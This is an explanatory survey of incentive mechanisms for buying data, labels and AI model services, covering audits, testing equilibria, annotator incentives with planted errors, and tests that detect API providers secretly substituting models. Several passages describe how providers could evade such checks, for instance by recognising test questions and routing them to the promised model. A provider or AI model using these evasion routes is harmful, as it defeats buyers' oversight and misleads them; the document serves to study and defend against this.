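A higher cutoff saves audits, but it gives weak students more than they deserve. Meir and colleagues call the average excess the bias. They prove that for any other method that meets the three requirements, there is a cutoff that needs no more audits and causes no more bias, whatever the mix of students.

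To see why, take any other method and raise its punishment for lying to the maximum. This doesn't tempt anyone to lie. Let γ be the most that a lie can then earn. Every honest student must receive at least γ, or some would lie, so the bias is at least as large as under the cutoff method. An honest student who reports t and escapes an audit must receive at least t. A liar who reports t therefore expects at least t − a(t + ξ), where a is the audit rate. This can't exceed γ, so a must be at least (t − γ)/(t + ξ), the audit rate of the cutoff method.

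Meir and colleagues apply the method to US income tax in 2013, where t is the share of income a taxpayer may keep. Nobody's tax rate was above about 40 percent, so a cutoff of 0.6 lets nobody keep too much. The tax office can then charge everyone correctly by auditing 30 percent of taxpayers, if it takes the entire income of anyone who lies. With a cutoff of 0.75, which limits the top rate to 25 percent, it needs to audit only 14.6 percent, and the bias is 0.003. For scores on the SAT, a US college admission test, auditing 20 percent of students keeps the bias below 5 percent of the grade.

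The tax office can avoid bias with so few audits because it knows that nobody's competence t is close to zero. If some people have a competence of zero and ξ = 0, it must audit everyone to avoid bias.

The teacher doesn't need to know the mix of students in advance. It can set each student's cutoff from the other students' reports, so no student can influence their own cutoff. With n students, this adds at most 1/n to the bias and requires no extra audits.

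### When the audit is noisy

An honest student can have a bad day, so a low score in the repeat exam doesn't prove that the student lied. Meir and colleagues therefore relax the second requirement, requiring only that honest students receive at least t on average. They assume that the audited score, s, is right on average but make no other assumption about its errors.

In their simplest solution, the teacher audits a student who reports r with probability r. The grade is r + 1/4 without an audit and 2s − 3/4 with one. A student with competence t who reports r expects

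(1 − r)(r + 1/4) + r(2t − 3/4) = 1/4 + 2rt − r²,

which is highest at r = t. An honest student expects 1/4 + t², which is never less than t because the difference is (t − 1/2)².

This solution needs many audits. If competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the teacher audits half the students and the average bias is 1/12. The lowest possible grade is −3/4. If audits were perfect and the limit on punishment were the same, the teacher could use a cutoff of 0.41 and get the same average bias by auditing only 11 percent of the students.

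A more general version reduces both audits and bias by punishing low scores more severely. Meir and colleagues don't know whether this version is the best possible. They conjecture that without negative grades, the teacher can do no better than choose at random between auditing everyone and giving everyone full marks.

Meir and colleagues also describe a "toy mechanism" for a teacher who knows exactly how many students have each level of competence, but not which students. If too many students claim some level, the teacher audits everyone who claims the highest such level. In the only equilibrium, all students are honest and the teacher audits nobody. They concede that a teacher is unlikely to know the numbers so precisely.

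### What carries over to data

These results concern reported competence rather than purchases, so they apply most directly to a buyer who pays each provider in proportion to its model's accuracy. If the buyer pays $1,000 for perfect accuracy and γ = 0.6, a provider that reports 90 percent accuracy receives $900, and the buyer checks a third of such reports.

But the buyer would also pay $600 to anyone who offered a useless model. This would attract new providers, a problem that a teacher with a fixed class doesn't have. The buyer could set γ to zero, but it would then have to check everyone unless it could do more to punish liars than refuse to pay them. Suppose each provider leaves a deposit, which it loses if it lies. With γ = 0, the buyer has to check 47 percent of the providers who report 90 percent accuracy if the deposit is $1,000, and 9 percent if it is $9,000.

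The audit rate also does not account for the cost of quality. A provider that promises a good model and secretly runs a cheap one saves money as well as collecting a higher fee, so it gains more than t − γ by lying. Meir and colleagues assume that each person's reward depends only on their own report. If a high report wins an order that would otherwise go to a rival, as in an auction, the gain from lying includes the profit on the whole order.

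For datasets, the buyer could define competence, t, as the lowest possible noise divided by the provider's own noise, v. If the lowest possible noise is 10, a provider with v = 20 has t = 0.5. But the buyer can only estimate v, so it needs the noisy version of the method, and even that requires an audit that is right on average. Dividing 10 by the sample variance overestimates t by about 2 percent on average for 100 normally distributed samples, so the buyer would have to correct the estimate first.

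### When the buyer can't promise to check

So far, we have assumed that the buyer will run the checks it has announced. But if those checks keep every provider honest, the buyer never finds a misstatement and is tempted to save money by skipping them, and providers who expect that have no reason to be honest.

Li and colleagues study a market in which the buyer can't commit to checking. The buyer decides whether to test the model, and how many right answers to require, at the same time as the provider decides what to deliver. They assume that each further gain in accuracy requires more training data than the last, and prove that the provider will then deliver either the model the buyer ordered or the worst one it has.

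The provider would always cheat if the buyer never tested, but would be honest if the buyer always ran a good test, which would make the test a waste of money. The only equilibrium is therefore a mixed one, in which the provider cheats with probability x and the buyer tests with probability a.

Let U_H and U_L be what the good and the weak model are worth to the buyer, c_H and c_L what they cost the provider, and π_H and π_L their chances of passing the test. The price is p and a test costs k. The provider has to cheat just often enough that the buyer gains as much by testing as by not testing, which gives

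x = (k + (1 − π_H)(U_H − p)) / ((1 − π_L)(p − U_L) + (1 − π_H)(U_H − p)).

Similarly, the buyer has to test just often enough that the provider earns as much by cheating as by being honest:

a = (c_H − c_L) / ((1 − π_L)(p − c_L) − (1 − π_H)(p − c_H)).

Suppose the good model is 90 percent accurate, is worth 200 to the buyer and costs the provider 40. The weak one is 80 percent accurate, is worth nothing to the buyer and costs the provider 10. The price is 100, and the buyer has 100 test items. If the buyer could see which model it was getting, it would gain 100.

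| | A test costs 20 | A test costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers needed to pass | 85 | 83 |
| How often the provider cheats | 26% | 8% |
| How often the buyer tests | 39% | 46% |
| Buyer's expected gain | 47 | 84 |

A cheaper test reduces cheating and makes the buyer more lenient, because the buyer has less reason to suspect the provider. A more accurate test also reduces cheating but can't eliminate it. Even if a test that cost 20 never made a mistake, the cheating rate x would be k/(p − U_L), or 20 percent.

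A higher price can benefit the buyer. With an error-free test that costs 20, raising the price from 50 to 60 would reduce cheating from 40 to 33 percent and increase the buyer's expected gain from 70 to 73. The buyer loses more by accepting the weak model at the higher price, so the provider has to cheat less often to keep the buyer from always testing.

Li and colleagues also describe a "trading trap". A good model is worth 1,000 to the buyer and is priced at 10, while a weak one is worth 11 and is priced at 9. Testing is almost free. If the buyer orders the good model and receives the weak one, it still gains 1 by accepting it, so a threat to reject it isn't credible and the provider always delivers the weak model. The buyer might as well order the weak model, gaining 2 instead of the 990 it would gain from the good one. If the provider charged 12 for the good model, the buyer would reject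 the weak one at that price, and the trap would disappear.

Li and colleagues also consider hiding the buyer's order until the provider has decided what it will deliver for each possible order. They conclude that neither side gains from this, even though it stops the provider from tailoring its cheating to the order. In their analysis, a buyer who places an order already expects it to be worth the price, so it skips testing to avoid the cost and possible errors. The provider anticipates this and always delivers its worst model, so buyers order only that one.

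This argument seems to leave out the mixed equilibrium. In the example above, a buyer who orders the good model expects to gain 47 whether or not it tests, so testing 39 percent of the time is still a best response. The provider doesn't need to see the order, since the good model is the only one worth ordering. The same behaviour therefore remains an equilibrium under privacy, and the market for good models need not collapse.

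### Commitment, penalties and the price of a check

These papers reach different answers mainly because they disagree about whether the buyer can commit to checking, how much it can take from a provider who cheats, and what a check costs.

A buyer can gain by committing in advance to a testing rate. If the buyer in the last example committed to testing slightly more than 39 percent of deliveries, at a cost of 20 per test, the provider would always deliver the good model. The buyer would lose about 9 to testing and wrongly rejected models, and gain 91 instead of 47. It could make this commitment by paying an outsider in advance to test randomly chosen deliveries.

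If the buyer can't commit to a testing rate, a larger fine paid to a third party doesn't reduce cheating. Suppose the test is error-free and costs 20, and a provider that fails it has to pay 400 to a third party. The buyer needs to test only 6 percent of deliveries, instead of 33 percent, to make the provider indifferent between cheating and being honest. But the cheating rate depends on what the buyer gains by testing, which hasn't changed, so the provider still cheats 20 percent of the time. Becker's trade-off between fines and checks therefore works only if the buyer can commit. If the buyer received the fine, it would have more reason to test, and cheating would fall to 4 percent, but it would also have a reason to fail honest providers.

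Both problems shrink as checks become cheaper. If the 100-item test cost 5 instead of 20, commitment would raise the buyer's gain by only 13, from 84 to 97. Li and colleagues also calculated results for five image classifiers with accuracies from 85.9 to 95.3 percent. When testing was free, about 300 test items were enough for the buyer to do almost as well as if it could see quality directly.

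## Can a provider pass the check without the quality?

More testing helps only if the test measures what the buyer wants. Every contract described so far rewards something observable, such as low variance, a high score on test items or agreement with other providers. If a provider can produce that result more cheaply than good data, it has a financial incentive to do so.

### Copied and invented data

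Paying per sample gives providers a reason to pad their data with fabricated samples. Clinton and colleagues point out that when rewards depend only on quantity, providers who fabricate data leave the honest ones worse off. Testing the variance does not solve this problem.

Provider A from the earlier example has v = 10, a cost of 0.12 per sample and an order of 258 samples for 38.73. If A takes only 26 readings and delivers each about ten times, its expected profit rises from 5.81 to about 27. Copying barely changes the variance, so these data still pass the lenient test about 79 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for honest data. The buyer's error is 10/26 = 0.38, ten times what it paid for, because n in the formula v/n counts only independent samples. The test can miss this because the variance does not show whether samples are independent.

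The buyer can search for repeated values, but that won't catch copies with small random changes or numbers from a generator, which can have any variance the provider likes.

Independent data help more. Suppose the buyer takes 20 readings of its own and compares their average with the provider's. If the provider's data are honest, the two averages differ by more than 1.44 only 5 percent of the time, so the buyer could reject any delivery above that threshold. A provider that guesses the average and misses by 5 will almost certainly fail. But the provider that copied 26 real readings fails only about 13 percent of the time, because its average is roughly right.

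A comparison this weak can still deter copying if the payment falls with the squared difference instead of stopping at a cutoff. Under Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy's formula for their broker, the deduction for A's own errors averages 31 if A takes all 258 readings and 307 if it takes only 26. Copying therefore saves A 28 in collection costs but adds an average of 276 in deductions. However, the buyer must be able to collect these deductions or pay a base large enough to cover them.

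Some false data will pass any comparison of this kind. Chen, Shen and Zheng acknowledge that their payments do not penalise false data that lead to the same conclusion as the real data, but they argue that such data can be hard to find. For a simple average they are easy to find, because any 258 numbers with the right mean will do. They do no harm to a buyer who wants only the mean, but they are useless to one who later wants to study how blood pressure varies with age.

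The contract can deal with both copying and invention by requiring each record to be traceable to its source and letting the buyer trace a random sample. For example, the buyer could measure the same patients again or ask a rater to explain a label. If one record in five is invented, tracing ten records finds at least one invented record 89 percent of the time, however realistic the invented records look. Tracing costs more per record than a statistical test, and it works only where the source still exists and privacy rules allow contact.

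### Test sets with a bias

When a buyer pays according to performance on test data, a provider can earn more by matching the errors in that data. Chen, Shen and Zheng warn that a biased test set can lead providers to bias their own data in the same direction. Suppose the buyer's test readings come from a monitor that reads 3 points high. Honest data then produce an extra squared error of 9 on the test, and a provider can remove it by adding 3 to every reading it submits.

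The bias can do damage even if no provider falsifies anything. Suppose half of a buyer's customers write in English and half in Spanish, but 90 percent of the test questions are in English. For the same money, a provider can make its model 2 points more accurate in English or 6 points more accurate in Spanish.

| Improvement | Gain on the test | Gain for the customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points in English | 1.8 points | 1 point |
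| 6 points in Spanish | 0.6 points | 3 points |

If the test overrepresents English, the provider will focus on improving the English data. If the buyer knows that the true mix of languages is even, it can fix this by giving each language half the weight in the payment formula. If the buyer doesn't know the mix, it can draw the test items at random from its own queries after delivery, which also keeps the provider from preparing for them. A flat payment would remove the incentive to copy the test's bias, but also any incentive to be careful.

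### Labels made with the help of AI

Many labelling platforms now show annotators an AI's suggested answer, which they can accept or correct. An annotator can therefore deliver quite accurate labels without looking at the data. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses what it costs to prevent this. It builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, who showed that paying for accuracy becomes more expensive as the AI improves.

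In this part, let p be the AI's error rate instead of a price. An annotator chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs c(e), and then finds and corrects an AI error with probability f(e). Each further bit of effort costs at least as much as the last and catches no more errors. The label is wrong only if the AI errs and the annotator misses it, so its accuracy is

1 − p(1 − f(e)).

If the buyer pays R for each correct label, the annotator expects to earn

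R × (1 − p(1 − f(e))) − c(e),

and works up to the point where R × p × f′(e) = c′(e). The rarer the AI's errors, the less often effort changes the outcome, so R has to rise in proportion to 1/p. Yin and colleagues prove that the average payment has to grow at least that fast under any payment that is linear in accuracy, if the annotator cares only about average earnings. Checking a random selection of labels and paying more for each correct one doesn't help.

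For example, let f(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, in dollars, so that the annotator chooses e = R × p. Suppose the buyer wants annotators to catch 80 percent of the AI's errors. This requires e = 0.8, which costs the annotator 32 cents per label.

| | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the annotator copies the AI | 90% | 99% |
| Accuracy if the annotator catches 80% of errors | 98% | 99.8% |
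| Pay needed per correct label (R) | $8.00 | $80.00 |
| Average payment per label | $7.84 | $79.84 |
| Annotator's profit from copying | $7.20 | $79.20 |
| Annotator's profit from working | $7.52 | $79.52 |

With the better AI, the buyer pays ten times as much and gets a tenth as many corrections. Nearly all of the payment is for the AI's accuracy, and the annotator gains only 32 cents by working.

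More elaborate schemes don't escape the problem, according to a more general theorem. It covers any payment that depends only on which labels are correct and doesn't fall when more of them are, including bonuses for overall accuracy, spot checks with known answers and rewards for agreeing with other annotators. To sustain a given effort, the average payment must be at least

C × log(1/p)

for an annotator who cares only about average earnings, where C depends on the effort. For cautious annotators the bound takes a different form, but it also grows without limit as p approaches zero. The logarithm grows slowly, so moving from p = 0.1 to p = 0.01 only doubles this minimum.

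Both theorems assume that pay is never negative. If the buyer could fine annotators, then at p = 0.01 it could pay 48 cents per label and charge $80 for each wrong one. The annotator would choose the same effort and just break even, but few people would accept an $80 fine on a 48-cent task.

The proof of the general theorem also requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate, but a buyer who knows the error rate p can tailor the rule to it. At p = 0.01, the buyer could get the same effort for about 80 cents per label, instead of $79.84, by paying $97.50 for a batch of 100 labels only if all of them are correct. However, the annotator would go unpaid 18 percent of the time, and the buyer would have to know the right answers to all 100 tasks, which would leave it little need for the labels. The batch would also have to grow as the AI improved, to 1,000 labels at p = 0.001.

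### Planting errors for annotators to find

Yin and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy. The buyer plants a share ρ of tasks on which the AI's suggestion is wrong and the buyer knows the right answer. It pays a bonus b for each planted task that the annotator gets right. Annotators know ρ and b but not which tasks are planted, and they choose their effort so that

ρ × μ(b) × f′(e) = c′(e),

where μ(b) is how much the bonus is worth to them. The AI's error rate has dropped out of the condition. Ordinary spot checks lack this property, because the AI gets most of those right too, so an annotator who copies it passes them.

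In the worked case, the condition becomes e = ρ × b, where e is the share of errors annotators catch, ρ is the share of tasks the buyer plants, and b is the bonus in dollars for a correct answer on a planted task. If the buyer plants one task in ten and pays an $8 bonus, annotators catch 80 percent of errors. The bonuses average 0.1 × 0.8 × $8 = 64 cents per task, whether the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time or 1 percent. Planting fewer tasks and raising the bonus in proportion keeps effort and average cost the same but makes annotators' earnings less predictable. Planting more tasks produces fewer new labels, because the buyer already knows the answers to planted tasks. If each task also carries a fixed payment of 64 cents, the bonus is $8, and planting costs almost nothing, the best share to plant is about 9 percent under the paper's formula.

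The paper combines planted tasks with a method for choosing which items to label, and tests the combination in simulations. One simulation used a survey of Americans' approval of how the presidential candidates behaved in their messages after the 2020 election, and another used a dataset on proteins. Compared with methods that ignored annotators' incentives, the combination needed about 80 percent less money to produce an equally precise estimate with the survey data, and about 70 percent less with the protein data. These savings come from both parts together. The simulated annotators followed the assumed formula for effort, so the simulations don't show how real people would respond. In a further simulation, the annotators valued money at 25 to 75 percent of what the buyer assumed, and the method still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives.

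Planted tasks fail if annotators can recognise them. An annotator's effort depends on how likely they think it is that an ordinary-looking task is planted. If that belief is 8 percent instead of 10, effort in the worked case falls from 0.80 to 0.64. If annotators can spot every planted task at a glance, they put no effort into the others. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that the AI made in the past, which look like any other AI error, but the supply is limited. Altering correct suggestions is easier on a large scale, but the alterations can look unnatural. For numerical labels, they also have to be the right size, because a careful annotator may accept a small change as close enough, while a large one is obvious.

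The annotators in the model have only the buyer's AI to help them, but a real annotator could ask another AI to check the suggestions. The second AI would probably catch most altered suggestions, since an AI could get the original answers right, but it might share the first AI's real mistakes. The bonus would then reward annotators for getting a second opinion from a similar AI. Testing annotators on the first AI's past mistakes protects better against this, especially if other AIs also make those mistakes.

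### Can a buyer tell which model answered?

With contracts that pay for results, like those of Saig and colleagues, the buyer doesn't need to detect whether the provider used a cheaper model. A buyer who pays by the token has to work out from the answers which model produced them.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. The test counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If matches are rarer between the two sources than within each of them, the sources probably differ. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77 percent chance of detecting changes such as a hidden watermark or compression, which saves money by storing the model's weights with fewer digits. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered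 Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

Substitution is harder to detect if it is partial or subtle. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that programs trained to recognise a model's style could not tell a compressed model from the original. Gao and colleagues' test did little better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version. Benchmark scores hardly changed, and a provider may recognise well-known benchmark questions and treat them differently. Cai, Shi and colleagues concluded that no method based on text alone was reliable against a determined provider.

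*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a service to make a trivial choice, such as picking a number or a colour. Each model picks some answers more often than others, and these answers differ between models. The paper reports high detection rates for 240 combinations of a promised model and a complete substitute, using five such questions and 250 requests at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents. However, a provider that recognised the questions could pass by sending them to the promised model.

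*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary prompts, which are harder to single out, to address partial substitution. The buyer needs a copy of the promised model, so the method works only for models whose weights are available.

1. For each answer, the buyer computes how surprising the text is to the promised model, compared with what that model would typically write.
2. It adjusts the assumed temperature, a setting for how random the answers are, until the whole batch looks typical on average. This allows for honest differences in settings.
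3. It counts the answers that still look very unusual. If there are more than an honest service would produce under any of 16 to 19 common configurations, it flags the service.

The table gives the chance of detection when a tenth of 200 answers came from a substitute for the model Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
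| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

Across two promised models and all their substitutes, the chance of detecting a substitution was at least 69 percent in 13 of 16 cases. Two older tests, including an adapted version of the one by Gao and colleagues, detected nothing under the same conditions with short answers. In the bottom right case, the chance of detection stayed at or below 7 percent even with 400 answers or with a quarter of the answers substituted.

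Compression also remains difficult. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) finds that its visibility depends on both the model and the question. If a share s of the answers come from the substitute, and each of those gives itself away with probability t, the buyer needs about

ln(1/δ) / (s × t)

queries to have a chance of 1 − δ of seeing at least one giveaway. With a tenth of the answers substituted and δ = 0.05, that is 60 queries if t = 0.5 and 300 if t = 0.1. Honest answers also trigger about 5 percent of false alarms in this method, so a value of t near 5 percent is useless.

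### The right model can still give bad service

Honest providers run the same model in different ways. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering the open model gpt-oss-120B and found that the best scored 9.5 points higher than the worst on a mathematics competition. A buyer who checks only the model's identity would treat them all as equal.

The audit by Zhang and colleagues contains a more extreme case. Of the 24 services they examined, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. All three resellers of Gemini-2.5-flash passed, although their accuracy on medical questions was less than half that of the official service. Either the test was wrong or something other than the model's identity lowered their accuracy.

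A quality test can also miss a substitution. In the fingerprint test, one reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.9 percent on a set of difficult science questions, against 44.6 percent for the real GPT-4o-mini, so a buyer who tested only those questions would have seen almost no difference. The gap was larger on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3 percent and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4 percent.

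Other faults show up only in longer conversations. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which resell access to many models. They used questions designed to reveal which model was running, and a 25-turn conversation in which the user states a preference, changes it halfway through and asks about it at the end. A gateway that secretly drops old messages to save money fails the conversation test even if it runs the right model. They found lost conversation memory, undisclosed model substitution and bills that did not match the advertised prices.

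A contract for a model service should therefore specify more than the model's name, such as the version, the compression, any hidden instructions and the length of conversation the service must handle. These terms also protect honest providers. In the tests for *API-TAIL*, a service that openly adds instructions to every request failed 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. If the contract allows such instructions, the buyer can include them in the reference it compares against.

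The penalty should be larger when the test catches cheating less often, though no fine deters a substitution that the test never detects. A test that catches 69 percent of cheats deters them if those caught lose the whole gain from cheating and pay a fine of at least 45 percent of that gain. This assumes that the buyer runs the test every time and that false alarms are rare.

For those cases the buyer needs the provider's cooperation. The contract could require the service to return the probability it gave to each token, which reveals much smaller changes than the text does. Or the model could run on secure hardware that certifies which program and weights it is using. In a trial with a small Llama model, Cai, Shi and colleagues found that the secure hardware reduced total output by less than 3 percent when handling 64 requests at once. With such hardware, the buyer has to trust the hardware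 maker instead of the provider. The certificate also doesn't show whether the promised model is good at the buyer's task.

### What would show that a check is sound?

A buyer should try a check on honest deliveries that vary as much as real ones do. If 59 of them pass without a false alarm, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5 percent. The variety matters as much as the number. When Mei and colleagues left out settings that discourage a model from repeating itself, their test wrongly flagged the developer's own service in 27 percent of audits with short answers. Including those settings lowered the rate to 3.5 percent.

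The buyer also needs to test the check on deliveries that it knows are bad. Zhang and colleagues set up six services, three honest and three using a substitute model. Their fingerprint test missed 5 percent of the substitutions, and Gao and colleagues' test missed 19 percent. These rates apply only to those three substitutions, which nobody was trying to hide. A stronger trial would be to pay an outside team for each bad delivery the team gets past the check.

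The buyer also has to examine some of the deliveries that passed, to check that passing predicts the quality they care about. With planted tasks, for example, experts could relabel 10,000 ordinary items. If the AI is wrong on 1 percent of them, the experts will find about 100 AI errors, enough to estimate the share that annotators caught to within about 8 percentage points. If annotators caught 80 percent of the planted errors but only 40 percent of the ordinary ones, they have probably learned to recognise the planted tasks, or the planted errors are too easy to catch.

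## Choosing several providers at once

The data auctions described so far give the whole order to one provider. That is the right choice if quality is a single number, but some buyers need data from several providers, and they can't work out which group to choose by scoring each bid separately.

### Why one source is cheapest when quality is a single number

We can measure the information in a delivery as n/v. In the scoring auction's first example, the buyer ordered 258 samples with v = 10, or 25.8 units of information. If the providers' errors are independent and the buyer weights each provider's data correctly, the total information is the sum of the units from each provider, and the mean squared error is 1 divided by that total.

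A unit from provider i costs the buyer sᵢ, which is the provider's price times its noise. If the buyer takes xᵢ units from each provider, its loss is

β/(x₁ + x₂ + …) + s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + …

The first part depends only on the total number of units, so it doesn't matter which provider supplies them. The second part is lowest when the provider with the lowest s supplies all of them. In the example, a unit cost 1.20 from the best provider and 1.50 from the runner-up. Moving five units to the runner-up would have added 1.50 to the cost of the data without reducing the error.

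### When the buyer needs more than one

This argument assumes that a unit of information is worth the same whoever supplies it. That isn't true if the buyer wants to estimate several things and, as in the earlier case of children and adults, no provider has good data on all of them.

Hu and colleagues also mention biases that affect all the data from one source. Suppose each clinic's monitor reads too high or too low by a fixed amount, and these amounts vary between clinics with a variance of 4. Taking 400 readings with v = 10 from one clinic gives the buyer a mean squared error of 4 + 10/400 = 4.025, and more readings from that clinic could never bring the error below 4. Taking 100 readings from each of four clinics reduces the error to 4/4 + 10/400 = 1.025, because the biases partly cancel out.

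The best provider may also be too small to supply all the buyer needs. Bhat, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *An Optimal Bidimensional Multi-Armed Bandit Auction for Multi-unit Procurement*, give the example of a hospital that buys a generic drug from several manufacturers because none can make enough. Only the manufacturer itself knows how much it can make, and it may gain by understating that amount.

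Suppose a buyer needs 10 units and pays every winner the price of the cheapest unit it turns down. One provider can supply 10 units at a cost of 1 each, another 2 units at 2 each, and a third 10 units at 5 each. If the first provider reports its full capacity, it sells 10 units at 2 each and makes a profit of 10. If it claims to have only 8, the buyer also needs the second provider's units, the price rises to 5, and the first provider's profit rises to 32.

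The buyer can prevent this by paying each provider what it would cost to replace that provider's units. The first provider then earns 34 from selling 10 units for 44, but only 32 from selling 8 units for 40, so it reports its full capacity. Bhat and colleagues generalize this to the condition that a provider's profit must never fall when it reports more capacity.

They assume that nobody overstates capacity, because the buyer would notice the missing units and could penalize the provider. That is reasonable for drugs, but a data provider can fill a shortfall with copied or invented samples.

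### Finding the cheapest set

If providers offer fixed packages, the buyer has to find the cheapest set of packages that meets its target. Economists call this step winner determination. Suppose a buyer needs 10 units of information to reach a mean squared error of 0.1, and receives offers from four new providers. A offers 6 units at a cost of 6, B offers 5 at a cost of 4, C offers 5 at a cost of 5, and D offers 10 at a cost of 12. The buyer has to take each package whole or not at all.

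| Set | Units | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 10 | 9 |
| A and B | 11 | 10 |
| A and C | 11 | 11 |
| D | 10 | 12 |

If each provider asks for its true cost, B and C win. The buyer then pays each winner its critical price, the highest price at which it would still have won. Without B, the buyer would choose A and C for 11. B wins as long as its price plus C's 5 is no more than 11, so its critical price is 6. Without C, the buyer would choose A and B for 10, so C's critical price is 10 − 4, which is also 6. The buyer pays 12 in total for data that cost 9 to provide.

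As in a second-price auction, a provider's own price affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid, so asking for the true cost is a dominant strategy. But the rule requires enough competition. If only B and C had made offers, the buyer would have needed both, and neither would have had a critical price. The buyer would then need to set a maximum price. The platform of Rontogiannis and colleagues, for example, pays its maximum price if only one provider still appears good enough.

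### Why the exact problem is hard

Each added provider roughly doubles the number of possible sets, from 15 with four providers to more than a billion with 30. Jain, Gujar and colleagues (2015) face the same problem when they choose a group of labellers in *An Incentive Compatible Multi-Armed-Bandit Crowdsourcing Mechanism with Quality Assurance*. This is the minimum knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of providers. Some large cases are still easy. If packages come in whole units and the target is modest, a computer can work out the cheapest way to reach 1 unit, then use that to find the cheapest way to reach 2, and so on up to the target.

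For other cases, Jain and colleagues use a quick rule whose answer never costs more than twice the minimum:

1. Sort the providers by price per unit of quality.
2. Go down the list, adding each provider that leaves the total below the target.
3. If a provider would bring the total up to the target, note that complete set as a candidate, but don't add the provider. Continue down the list.
4. Choose the cheapest candidate.

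In the example, B comes first at 0.80 per unit. Adding any one of the others would complete the set, at a total cost of 10 with A, 9 with C or 16 with D, so the rule also selects B and C.

A quick rule has to be monotone, which means that a winner still wins if it improves its bid. Many sensible-looking rules are not monotone. Suppose a buyer adds providers in order of price per unit, lowest first, until it has at least 10 units, then goes through the list in the same order and drops anyone it no longer needs. X asks 2 for 3 units, Y asks 3 for 3 units, and Z asks 14 for 7 units. The buyer adds all three, then drops X. If Y had asked 1 instead, it would have been first on the list, and the buyer would have dropped it rather than X. So if Y's true cost is 1, it loses with an honest bid but can win by asking for 3. No critical price can correct this, because there is no single price below which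 Y wins and above which it loses.

Jain and colleagues prove that their rule is monotone, so critical prices exist. The buyer has to calculate them with the same rule it uses to choose winners. Suppose ties go in alphabetical order. If B asks for slightly more than 5, A moves to the top of the list, and the rule chooses A and C. B's critical price is therefore 5 under this rule, compared with 6 under exact optimisation. If the buyer chose by the quick rule but paid 6, a provider in B's place with a cost of 5.50 would not be chosen if it asked for its true cost, but it could win by asking for 4.50 and make a profit of 0.50.

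### What a false quality report does

Critical prices remove the gain from misstating a price, but not the gain from misstating what the package contains. Suppose A has 6 units but claims 10. It now appears to meet the whole target at a price of 6, so it wins alone. Its critical price is 9, because B and C would otherwise have won at a total cost of 9. A earns 3 instead of nothing, and the buyer is 4 units short. The buyer's mean squared error is 1/6, or about 0.167, instead of 0.1.

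B could gain even more. If B alone claimed 10 units, the buyer would pay it 11, the cost of buying from A and C, and B would earn 7 instead of 2.

A monotone selection rule, under which improving a winning bid never makes it lose, also favours a provider who only claims to offer more. The critical price is then based on the units claimed, not the units delivered.

The buyer could test each delivery and withhold payment if it fails, as in Hu and colleagues' auction for one provider. A would then lose the 6 it spent. But the buyer would still be short of data, and splitting an order among several providers weakens the tests. With 258 samples from one provider, the lenient test's safety margin is about 14 percent. If five providers deliver about 52 samples each, the margin rises to 32 percent, and a provider that understates its noise by about a third passes roughly half the time. Hu and colleagues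 leave an auction for several providers to future work, since it would have to set every provider's price and quantity together.

### Learning quality instead of asking for it

The buyer can also learn quality by grading a long series of similar tasks, as the platform of Rontogiannis and colleagues does when it looks for a single provider. Jain and colleagues describe a company that asks several consultants whether to buy a share, follows the majority, and finds out by the end of the day who was right. Asking more consultants makes the advice more accurate. If each is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time with three consultants and 94.2 percent with five.

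The company wants the cheapest group whose error rate is below α, but it knows neither the consultants' accuracy, q, nor their costs. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which someone has to choose between trying options to learn about them and using the one that looks best. The auction runs as follows:

1. Everyone bids a cost, and everyone works on the first task.
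2. After each graded task, the buyer calculates an upper and a lower limit for each worker's accuracy.
3. It finds the cheapest group that would meet the target if all its members were as good as their upper limits.
4. If that group would also meet the target at the lower limits, the buyer uses it for all remaining tasks. Otherwise everyone works on the next task too.

After m graded tasks, the limits for each of K workers are the worker's average plus or minus

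√( ln(2K/μ) / (2m) ),

where μ is the risk of error that the buyer accepts. With a probability of at least 1 − μ, the answer to each task meets the accuracy target, and the group that the buyer finally settles on is the cheapest one that qualifies. This assumes that all the workers together are accurate enough.

The learning phase lasts at most 2 ln(2K/μ)/d² tasks, where K is the number of workers and d is how precisely the buyer must know their accuracy to tell qualifying groups from the rest. With ten workers, μ = 0.05 and d = 0.1, the limit is about 1,200 tasks. Halving d raises it to about 4,800.

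Everyone works during the learning phase because the choice of whom to test mustn't depend on the bids. With step 4 as it stands, the rule is monotone, meaning that a worker who lowers its bid never gets fewer tasks. A cheaper version that tests only some workers isn't monotone. Monotonicity lets Jain and colleagues use an existing method to set payments so that workers do best by reporting their true costs, whatever the grades turn out to be. The method makes random choices of its own, and the guarantee holds on average over these.

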